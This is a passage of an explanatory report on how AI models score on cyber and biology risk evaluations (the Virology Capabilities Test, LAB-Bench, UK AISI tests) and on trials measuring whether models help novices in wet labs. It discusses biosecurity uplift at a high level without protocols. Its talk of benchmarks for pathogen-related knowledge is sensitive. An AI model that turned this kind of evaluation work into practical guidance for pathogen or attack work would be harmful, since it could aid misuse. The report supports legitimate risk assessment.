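Testers replaced or supplemented each set of tasks as models mastered it, and scores on each new set started low. In May 2024, models solved most of the high-school tasks but few of the university ones. That autumn, the best model scored 90% at the non-expert level and 36% at the next level up. By 2026, the two lowest levels left little room for improvement, with The Decoder reporting that Mythos Preview scored about 95% and 85% on them.

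A simple model shows how steady progress can produce this pattern. Let a be a model's ability and d the difficulty of a test, measured on the same scale, and suppose that the model's success rate is:

1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

If ability rises by 2 units a year, the scores on an easy and a hard test develop as follows.

| Year | Ability | Easy test (d = 2) | Hard test (d = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 0.2% |
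| 1 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 4 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 6 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 8 | 99.8% | 88% |

Although ability grows at the same rate throughout, testers who switch from the easy test to the hard one in year 2 see the score drop from 88% to 12% and then climb again. Someone who follows only the hard test sees almost no progress for a year, then rapid progress.

Anthropic's competition results show how much a model's score depends on the choice of test. In March 2025, Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges in a contest for high-school students and finished in the top 3% of more than 10,000 teams. In April, it entered two of the hardest professional competitions and solved no challenges in either. About 70% of the teams in the first of these two competitions also solved none.

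A time horizon puts easy and hard cyber tasks on a common scale by measuring the length of task that models can complete half the time. UK AISI estimates that this length grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

### Models as modest helpers

Through most of this period, testers thought models gave modest help and were most useful to people who already had the skill to direct them. Wan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no evidence that AI systems outperformed conventional tools and manual techniques at finding weaknesses in real software. They thought attackers with deep security knowledge might get more out of Llama than their tests had. Zhang, Perry and colleagues considered the risk from existing agents limited because the agents failed at difficult tasks, but warned that agents might soon far surpass other tools.

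When UK AISI staff worked with the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on tasks it had failed, the model often completed part of the task. On one task, it found every device on a simulated network and made a correct plan, but could not carry out the plan even with human guidance. On another, it failed to write a working attack even after receiving the right strategy and part of the code. A user would have needed enough skill to complete the remaining steps.

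Models looked most useful for their speed. At a competition for technology companies in June 2025, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges within an hour, which put it in fourth place. It solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. Anthropic concluded that models could take over simple tasks and leave experts more time for hard ones.

The idea that models mainly helped skilled people had little experimental support. In Meta's trial, novices did slightly better with the model and experts slightly worse, though either difference could be due to chance. Anthropic also reported banning a user with limited coding ability who had used Claude to develop malware. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) questioned whether such tests reflected the actual danger. The two government institutes cautioned that their results might understate what models could do, because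 they had spent much less on each task than hiring a person would cost.

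## Biology question benchmarks: how models passed the experts, 2024–2025

The early biology trials tested planning and access to information, but critics pointed out that much of the difficulty in biology is getting experiments to work. In April 2025, SecureBio, a nonprofit biosecurity organization, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a written test of that practical knowledge. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory problem and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and 221 of them include an image.

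SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search. SecureBio also excluded questions on general laboratory methods and on a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

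To set a human baseline, SecureBio asked virologists to name their areas of expertise and gave each one questions from those areas only. With internet access, they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test.

### Why the scores are so low

In the usual format, each question lists between four and ten statements, and the test-taker has to select every correct one and no incorrect ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies the VCT to models that anyone can download, gives the scoring rule. In words, it is:

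accuracy = questions with exactly the right selection / all questions

There is no partial credit, so guessing scores very little. If at least one statement is correct, a question with four statements has 15 possible answers, and one with ten has 1,023.

The rule also magnifies differences in knowledge. Suppose that someone judges each statement correctly with probability q, that the judgements are independent, and that a question has k statements. The expected score is then:

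qᵏ

If a question has six statements, a person who judges each one correctly 78% of the time gets all six right about 23% of the time. At 87% per statement, that rises to about 43%. These figures are close to the actual scores of the experts and o3. This is only an illustration, because real judgements are not independent and the number of statements varies, but it suggests that o3 could double the experts' score with a much smaller advantage on each statement.

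### What beating 94% of the experts means

SecureBio reported that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists. To calculate this figure, it compared the model with one expert at a time, on the questions that this expert had answered:

percentile = experts outscored on their own questions / all experts

o3 outscored a virologist if it got more of the same questions right, for example 9 out of 20 when the virologist got 5. Comparing scores on the same questions is fairer than comparing averages, because some specialties may have harder questions.

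o3 outscored 94% of the experts but still failed more than half of the questions. The experts were volunteers, not a random sample of virologists, so the 94% may not apply to the whole profession. Each comparison is also noisy, because a model that averages 44% will vary by about 11 percentage points (one standard error) on a set of 20 questions. On one of SecureBio's later tests, one expert had answered only two questions.

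A percentile also stops rising once a model has beaten everyone, as the results for later models show.

| Model | Release | VCT score | Experts outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | mid-2026 | about 54% | 100% |

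The experts' low scores surprised SecureBio. A few virologists had agreed on the answer to each question, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts often miss this consensus. It thought models did better because they had learned from the writing of many specialists. SecureBio had also removed the questions for which the internet was most useful, which probably lowered the experts' scores. Errors in the answer key are a less convincing explanation, because they would have lowered the models' scores too. However, SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, and it wondered how to measure progress once experts were no longer a reliable standard.

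### When models passed the experts, and when anyone noticed

SecureBio also tested older models and found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the median expert. Google first released that model in February 2024, 14 months before the test came out. Models could have passed the median expert somewhat later than that, because Google updated Gemini 1.5 Pro during 2024 and a later version may have been stronger. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025), a talk by a SecureBio researcher, reports that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, also matched the median virologist.

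The delay arose mainly because nobody had a suitable test. In the summer of 2024, SecureBio was still recruiting virologists at a conference to write questions, although models had already reached the level it would later measure. UK AISI did notice some of the change, reporting in May 2024 that several models answered its private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training.

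Lennart Justen's *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, published in May 2025, covers a longer period. It tested 27 models, released between November 2022 and April 2025, on eight biology benchmarks. On the VCT questions without images, the best score rose more than fourfold over the period, and o3 scored about twice as high as the experts. Part of that rise comes from the strict scoring. In the six-statement illustration, a model that improved from 70% to 88% of statements right would quadruple its score.

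The rise began without reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which was a reasoning model, both beat the median expert. Justen found that extended reasoning features usually improved the scores of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that telling a model to think step by step made little difference.

SecureBio's full-test scores look more like a steady climb that later slowed than a sudden jump. If Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about the same as the average expert, the best score rose by about 1.4 percentage points a month between February and October 2024, then by about 1.7 points a month until the release of o3. Three models are too few to establish that the trend changed between those periods. From o3 to GPT-5.5, a year later, the pace fell to about 0.7 points a month, although errors in the answer key could be holding back the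 latest scores.

### The UK AI Security Institute's biology results

UK AISI published results from its own private tests in its December 2025 trends report. The biology set has more than 280 open-ended questions about experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of computer tools. Automated graders score the answers, which avoids the VCT's all-or-nothing rule but makes the results depend on the graders' accuracy. PhD-level experts averaged 38%.

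Models passed the experts at different times on different kinds of task:

| Task | When a model first passed the standard |
|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | early 2024 |
| Written troubleshooting questions | mid-2024 |
| Writing a feasible laboratory protocol | late 2024 |
| Troubleshooting questions with images | mid-2025 |

The standard for the three kinds of question was expert performance. The standard for protocols was a score of at least 5 out of 10, and a lower score meant that an essential component was missing. UK AISI also checked some of the protocols in a wet lab.

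The institute reports most scores relative to the expert baseline, not as a share of the available marks. On biology questions, the best models were about 40% below that baseline in 2022 and 60% above it in 2025. The baseline was 38%, so the models' scores rose from roughly 23% to 61% of the available marks. On troubleshooting, the best systems scored almost 90% higher than experts. The expert baseline for biology troubleshooting was 44%, which implies a model score of about 83% and leaves little room for further improvement.

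The report's summary describes this last result as models being up to 90% better than experts at "providing troubleshooting support for wet lab experiments". The test consisted of written questions, and no one tried the advice in an experiment. The questions with images are closer to a beginner's situation because UK AISI based them on problems a novice would meet when following a protocol, such as contamination or an instrument reading that is hard to interpret.

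Agents also got better at design work. They became able to find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, without being told which sequences to look for. But they still struggled to design a whole plasmid. One of their errors was joining the pieces in the wrong order.

### LAB-Bench and the tests that filled up

Many developers also used LAB-Bench, which the research organization FutureHouse released in 2024. It covers everyday research tasks, such as finding information in papers, reading figures, working with DNA sequences and correcting laboratory protocols. The questions are multiple-choice to make grading easier. Random guessing on questions with four options would score about 25%, which is higher than the expert average on the VCT.

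Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, argue that the VCT is more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench, which was not designed to measure dangerous abilities. LAB-Bench's protocol questions, for instance, require the model to find an error that the question writers inserted into a published protocol, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg are even more critical of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), whose 1,273 biology questions often reminded them of a science quiz.

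In early 2023, models scored below the expert baselines on most public biology benchmarks. Two years later, they scored clearly above them. By June 2025, LAB-Bench and WMDP were considered largely saturated. Of the three benchmarks that developers used most, only the VCT still left much room for improvement.

A benchmark can saturate well below 100%. Justen found that scores on WMDP's biology questions and on two general biology benchmarks had levelled off below 100%, probably in part because some of the official answers were wrong. If 10% of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 90%, and a higher score may only mean that the model has learned the test's mistakes.

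Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) responded with *LABBench2*, a harder version of their LAB-Bench benchmark. It has more than 1,900 tasks, most of which require a written answer or a working design instead of a multiple-choice answer. A model may have to find the right paper before it can read the figure in question. Accuracy on comparable groups of tasks fell by 26 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model. As with the cyber tests, accuracy fell because the tasks were harder.

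### The scores in 2026

SecureBio has added three tests to the VCT. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse. World-Class Biology requires written answers that only a handful of specialists would know.

The table combines expert scores, results for OpenAI's models from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and its earlier assessment of GPT-5.5, and results for downloadable models from Reflection AI.

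| Test | Experts | OpenAI model | Best of 13 downloadable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 22% | about 54% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 56% (questions without images) |
| Molecular biology | below 33% | about 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 59% |
| Human pathogens | below 31% | 65% (GPT-5.5) | 61% |
| World-Class Biology | below 14% | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 48% |

The last two columns are not exactly comparable because Reflection AI ran only the 107 questions without images from a revised, 279-question version of the VCT, and used its own graders for World-Class Biology. Still, downloadable models appear close to OpenAI's on the selection tests and well behind on the rarest knowledge. All 13 models beat the expert reference score on the pathogen test, the lowest with 48%, so beating the experts no longer distinguishes one model from another.

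Refusals complicate these comparisons. Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than half of the molecular biology questions and over 90% of the pathogen questions. Counting refusals as errors would understate the model's ability, but excluding them means scoring it on a different, possibly easier, set of questions. GPT-5.5 refused almost none of the questions on these two tests.

The version tested also matters. An early checkpoint of GPT-5.5 scored 53% on World-Class Biology in April 2026. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. The six-point difference between the two GPT-5.5 scores could come from a later checkpoint or a change in the test set-up, and it is two-thirds as large as the reported gain from GPT-5.5 to Sol.

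The best scores on SecureBio's four tests are between 54% and 68%, so none of the four is strictly saturated, but the older tests largely are. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues argue that most biology benchmarks ask narrow questions that test only knowledge, and introduce 750 tasks that experts wrote to resemble real research.

RAND has looked at saturation question by question. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, use item response theory, a method that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. In its simplest form, it uses the same curve as the illustration of easy and hard cyber tests. If a model has a probability p of solving a task, the information that the task provides about the model's ability is proportional to:

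p × (1 − p)

The variance of a pass/fail result is 0.25 for a task that the model solves half the time and about 0.02 for one that it solves 98% of the time. Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but that a group of harder tasks still separates the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risk. An average over all tasks would partly hide those gains, because scores on the easy ones have little room to improve.

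### Can a written test capture laboratory skill?

Sceptics of biological risk from AI argue that laboratory success depends on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and includes manual skills that written questions do not test.

SecureBio designed the VCT with part of this objection in mind. It asked virologists for problems that people usually solve by showing a colleague a picture of their cells, not by reading a textbook. It argues that the test covers exactly the points where someone without experienced guidance is most likely to fail. It accepts that asking such detailed questions already takes some expertise, but says tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can help a beginner get that far.

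This is good evidence against the claim that models know only textbook facts. It is weaker evidence of physical skill, because recognizing why an experiment probably failed does not give anyone the dexterity to repeat it properly. The test also covers only single answers, as Cai acknowledges, and not the longer exchange that someone in a laboratory would need.

Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of physical skill, since expert virologists do not seem to treat it as much harder to overcome than other obstacles. They see the VCT results as a reason to take the risk more seriously, but are wary of inferring uplift from any question-based test.

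Few of the virologists seemed to be getting this help in 2025. SecureBio asked some of the VCT participants whether a model that did as well as they had would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none was using a language model for work at the time.

In experiments so far, models have helped novices greatly on computer-based tasks, but Hong and colleagues found no such advantage in their wet-lab trial. UK AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. That correlation could arise because more capable or determined people also asked more questions. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* still described the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk as an open question.

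## Wet-lab trials: novices at the bench in 2025, reanalysed in 2026

Written tests could not show whether a beginner can use a model's knowledge to carry out a working experiment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, published in December 2025, describes an early attempt to find out, a pilot run by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. The participants were ten employees of the laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. They had about three days to put a piece of DNA into bacteria and make the bacteria produce proinsulin, the harmless precursor of insulin. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

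On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished the task, compared with one of the five in the control group. Most of the failures came on the second day, when participants had to grow the bacteria to the right stage and then switch on production of the protein. With so few people, the gap is weak evidence that o1 helped. If o1 had made no difference, random assignment would still have put at least three of the four successful people in the o1 group 26% of the time.

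Those who failed could try again, and one more person in each group succeeded. The paper gives final totals of four out of five with o1 and three out of five without it, although the control-group successes it describes add up to two. An expert helped anyone who got stuck, so the control group had more than the internet to rely on.

The pilot's observations are more useful than its totals. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could talk and process video kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. Switching to a text-only set-up with o1 seemed to solve that problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. The team concluded the task was too easy to reveal uplift, since people without AI could mostly complete it. It recommended dividing future tasks into stages that participants can attempt even if they have failed an earlier stage.

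### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By the time the pilot appeared, a much larger trial had already finished. Hong and colleagues ran it from June 26 to August 22, 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for the nonprofit Active Site, and published the results in February 2026. The trial randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI models and the internet and 76 to work with the internet alone. They had 39 sessions of four hours each to complete five tasks:

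- micropipetting: measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately
- cell culture: thawing human cells and keeping them healthy through three rounds of growth
- molecular cloning: joining pieces of DNA into two specified plasmids
- virus production: using cells to make a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes
- RNA quantification: measuring how much of a particular RNA a sample contains

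The core sequence of cell culture, cloning and virus production stands in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organizers used harmless materials and chose tasks that did not connect to each other. They also supplied the DNA for virus production, so people could attempt that task even if they had failed at cloning, but they had to succeed at cell culture first.

Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Nobody could ask another person for help, even on online forums. The organizers blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four of the 76 later admitted to using AI once or occasionally, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

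The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. These included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start, and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. Before random assignment, everyone took a four-hour course on using language models.

These novices were unrepresentative of the general public. About 81% were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject, although none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The 127 who took a nonverbal reasoning test averaged 115, against a population average of 100. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had almost twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Prior biology experience, which varied little, made no measurable difference.

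### Safeguards against bias

Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before participants began work, whereas OpenAI's 2024 trial had no designated main outcome. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups. Two couriers who had no part in scoring collected the samples and mixed those from both groups. The people who assessed the samples and analyzed the data did not know who had used AI. Participants did know, which could have affected how hard they tried.

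On the second day, the team relaxed the pipetting standard that participants had to meet before moving on to other tasks, because few were meeting it. After the trial, it lowered the threshold for virus production to a fifth of the original level, because it had given participants too little DNA to make the original level realistic. It also replaced its planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. The team made these changes before it learned which participants were in which group, so it could not have chosen them to favor one result.

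Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, helped fund the trial. Each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but neither had authority over the design.

### Who finished what

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without it. The p-value of 0.759 comes from a one-sided test, which could detect only better performance by the AI group. If the models had no effect, the AI group would do at least this well relative to the control group about 76% of the time.

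| Task | With AI | Control group | Difference in points (95% interval) | P (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 0.192 |
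| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 0.290 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues had recruited enough people to detect a rise in core completion from about 19% to 40%. The interval for the difference excludes a gain that large, but it does not exclude a gain of 5 points, which would almost double the control group's observed rate.

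Accounts of the cell-culture result differ because the paper analyses it in two ways. Among everyone who was randomly assigned, 53 of 77 people with AI succeeded and 42 of 76 without it, a difference that is not statistically significant (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 51 of 64 with AI succeeded (79.7%) and 40 of 64 without it (62.5%), a difference that is significant (P = 0.025).

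The AI group had 11 more successes in both analyses. The second analysis excludes 25 people, split about evenly between the groups, only four of whom succeeded. The first is more reliable because removing people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks, and a p-value of 0.025 would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for even three tasks. The models probably helped with cell culture, but the trial does not establish that they did.

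### Faster progress and the pooled estimate

Speed provides somewhat stronger evidence that the models helped. People with AI took an average of 33 days to succeed at cell culture and the control group took 39, a difference of six days (95% interval 1 to 11). These averages count people who never succeeded as taking the whole period. Successful participants needed a median of three attempts with AI and four without it. In micropipetting, the median time to success was two days with AI and three without it. The other tasks showed no significant difference in speed.

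The AI group also led at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, all but the completion of both plasmids in the cloning task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the count as 16 of 17. Both counts look more impressive than they are because the steps are not independent. Participants have to start a task before reaching any later step, so a group that starts more tasks will tend to stay ahead for several steps.

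A statistical model of how far each person got avoids counting the same lead repeatedly. It estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The benefit seems to have been greatest at the beginning, when participants had to work out what a task involved and which materials to request.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a model that was not part of their original plan. In simplified form, it assumes:

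log-odds of success = ease of the task + skill of the participant + effect of AI on that task

The model lets the effect of AI vary between tasks but treats the five effects as related, so each task's result informs the estimates for the others. It estimates that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI raises the success rate on such a task is about 86%.

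For the core sequence, the same model estimates a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The model gives little weight to the nine people who finished the sequence and much more to the hundreds of results on individual tasks. This is sensible if AI helps similarly with all the tasks. But if AI helps people grow cells and misleads them about DNA, an average across tasks hides the problem that stops them from finishing.

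### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their answers. The table shows each group's median forecast for completing the core sequence. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

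| Forecasters | Control group | With AI | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters' predictions came closest to the actual completion rates, and the virologists' were furthest off. But the virologists expected the smallest proportional gain from AI. Their main mistake was to overestimate beginners, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work was to learn. With only 17 virologists, though, the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

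The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. An outbreak counted as major if it killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

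This is a small change for a result that surprised most of the forecasters, but novices with chatbots are only one possible source of an outbreak. Evidence of a large uplift would have changed their estimates more. When they were asked to imagine a 2026 repeat in which 25% of people with AI and 5% of the control group completed the core tasks, their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Parry and colleagues describe this as a doubling of the risk in response to a fivefold uplift.

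### Wrong advice in the cloning task

The trial's results seemed to support the view that hands-on skill was the main barrier. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials for the cloning task, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to make both plasmids, so it looked as if 44 had known what to use but failed at the bench.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published a different account of these failures in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on one decision in the cloning task. Participants had to work out which of 17 DNA pieces would fit together and which method would join them. This requires comparing sequences on a screen, with no manual skill, so a good model should be able to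 do it.

Many people had requested both correct and incorrect pieces. The original coding counted this as success, but it did not show whether they knew which pieces to use. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked at what each person had used in their last attempt. Of these people, 27 had used the wrong pieces, including the four the original coding had counted as wrong. Another four had the right pieces but the wrong method, which left 29 with a combination that could have worked.

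| What happened to the 77 people with AI | Original coding | Recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Made a choice that could not work | 4 | 31 |
| Made a workable choice but did not succeed | 44 | 17 |
| Made both plasmids | 12 | 12 |

Counting only people who made a workable choice raises the success rate from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). Of the 65 people who failed, 31 had made a choice that could not have worked, however good their manual skills. In their conversations, the models had often given them wrong advice.

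Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the 41% is an upper estimate of how often novices could do the practical part. People who picked the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench, so the others might have done worse even with the right pieces. The recoding also relies on the last attempt, and someone who failed with a workable choice may then have switched to a wrong one.

A model can give wrong advice without leaving people worse off than if they had used the internet. The control group faced the same choice, and 14 of its 76 members made both plasmids, about the same as in the AI group. Researchers would need to recode both groups in the same way to tell whether the models made that choice easier or harder.

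Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the 2025 models with models from 2026. They report that the newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants and handle badly written questions much better. They conclude that a trial with newer models could find more uplift.

Better advice on this decision might have changed the result, and a rough calculation suggests by how much. If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had made a workable choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have made both plasmids. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the control group. In the actual trial, a third of those who made the plasmids also completed the other core tasks. If that proportion held, about eight people in the AI group would have finished the sequence instead of four, compared with five in the control group.

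Correcting this one mistake could therefore have doubled the AI group's completion rate without producing a statistically significant result. The calculation makes a favourable assumption about the novices' manual skill, but it leaves out any help that newer models might give with the other tasks.

### How much of the barrier is hands-on skill?

The Los Alamos team began from the common view that a lack of skill stops untrained people in biology more than a lack of knowledge does. SecureBio disputed this a week before the reanalysis appeared. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for several things that differ greatly in how hard they are to learn. Some of it is muscle memory, some is expert judgment that nobody has written down, and some exists only in teams that work together.

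Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure reliably, or to recognize common problems such as contamination, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions, or to diagnose a failure that no manual describes, can take years. They accept that a lack of expert judgment is an obstacle for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse do not require such judgment.

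They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer organisms. Some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. These examples show that many people can learn basic laboratory work. But most of them had teachers, and the iGEM competitors worked in teams, so the examples are weaker evidence about someone who works alone.

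The Active Site trial is better evidence on that point because its participants had no teacher. More than half of the control group learned to grow human cells without AI. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge cell health from a mentor. The result supports the claim that basic manual skills are a weak barrier.

The virus production results are harder to reconcile with SecureBio's argument. The organizers supplied the DNA, yet only 18% of the AI group and 12% of the control group succeeded. Some of those who failed never attempted virus production because they had not finished cell culture or had run out of time. Even so, the whole sequence was much harder for novices than its most familiar part. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, and the trial did not test how hard it would be to obtain materials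 and set up a workspace.

Jia and colleagues are right that basic technique and expert judgment should count as separate obstacles, but a model can help with both or with neither. In the trial, the models seem to have helped with cell culture, which people often describe as a matter of feel, and failed at comparing DNA sequences, which relies entirely on written information. This pattern does not fit the usual division between book knowledge, which a model can supply, and bench skill, which it cannot.

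### Weak models or a lasting barrier

The trial's null result has two main interpretations. If participants failed because they lacked manual skill, better models would change little until they could teach it, and high benchmark scores would remain a poor guide to what novices can do. If they failed because the models gave wrong advice, the result applies mainly to the models of mid-2025 and may already be out of date.

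For the cloning task, the reanalysis supports the second reading. Nearly twice as many people failed after an unworkable choice as after a workable one. The surveys are consistent with this. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped. Hong and colleagues had suggested that newer tools designed for biology make fewer errors when analyzing DNA sequences.

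The first reading still has some support. At least 17 people chose correctly but could not make both plasmids, and the recoding does not cover virus production, where success was also rare. SecureBio, the source of both articles, also created the Virology Capabilities Test, and the trial had seemed to cast doubt on that test's high scores. But the notebooks are direct evidence of what people used, and they show that the original coding overstated how many failed at the bench.

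A third explanation is that the participants did not know how to use the models well. One of the trial's organizers, writing for METR (2026), considers this an important reason why such trials may underestimate real-world help. Another is that it can take months for others to build useful tools around a new model. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. But participants who used the models more did not succeed more often, so practice alone may not have been enough. Better models could also reduce this problem if they take less skill to use.

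The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times more successful at this kind of work. It is weak evidence about newer models and no evidence about experienced biologists. The METR post argues that researchers should start piloting trials with experts now, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

Repeating the trial with 2026 models would be the most direct way to choose between the two readings. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as something for the future. According to METR, the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run them, rather than cost. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and adding another model for the same participants would cost little.

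Developers continue to test models on laboratory problems without human participants. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. The novices in Cambridge also had to interpret everyday laboratory data, including failed experiments and ambiguous images, but a test of agents cannot show whether a novice would act correctly on an agent's answer.

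Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict the results of repeating the trial in 2026 and in 2030. The median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters knew the original results but did not know that many participants had used DNA pieces that could never have worked.

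## Computer-based biology trials with novices and experts, 2025–2026

The mid-2025 models helped novices considerably with computer-based biology tasks, though they gave novices no clear advantage in Active Site's wet lab. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio and the AI data and testing company Scale AI, published a trial in which 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks. The group with AI could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models, including Claude Opus 4 once it came out halfway through the trial. The control group used the internet without AI summaries.

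The trial combined two experiments. In one, ten people with non-scientific backgrounds, such as degrees in English or film, spent two months answering questions from six sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio's three newer tests and LAB-Bench. Each person alternated between working with and without AI, so that differences in ability between people would not distort the comparison. In the other experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds to work with or without AI. Most did a single long coding or design task, and the longest task had a 13-hour limit.

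People with AI did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets. They scored 27.7% against its 5.1% on the VCT, 41.3% against 10.4% on the pathogen test, and 78% against 17% on one coding task.

The exception was a long virology design problem, on which the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, a difference that was not significant. All participants received the scientific paper that described the method, so they had to interpret a source instead of finding one. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage. They also accidentally left part of the instructions out of the participants' version.

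### What "4.16 times as accurate" means

The trial's headline figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the two accuracies. If p₁ is the accuracy with AI and p₀ the accuracy without it:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

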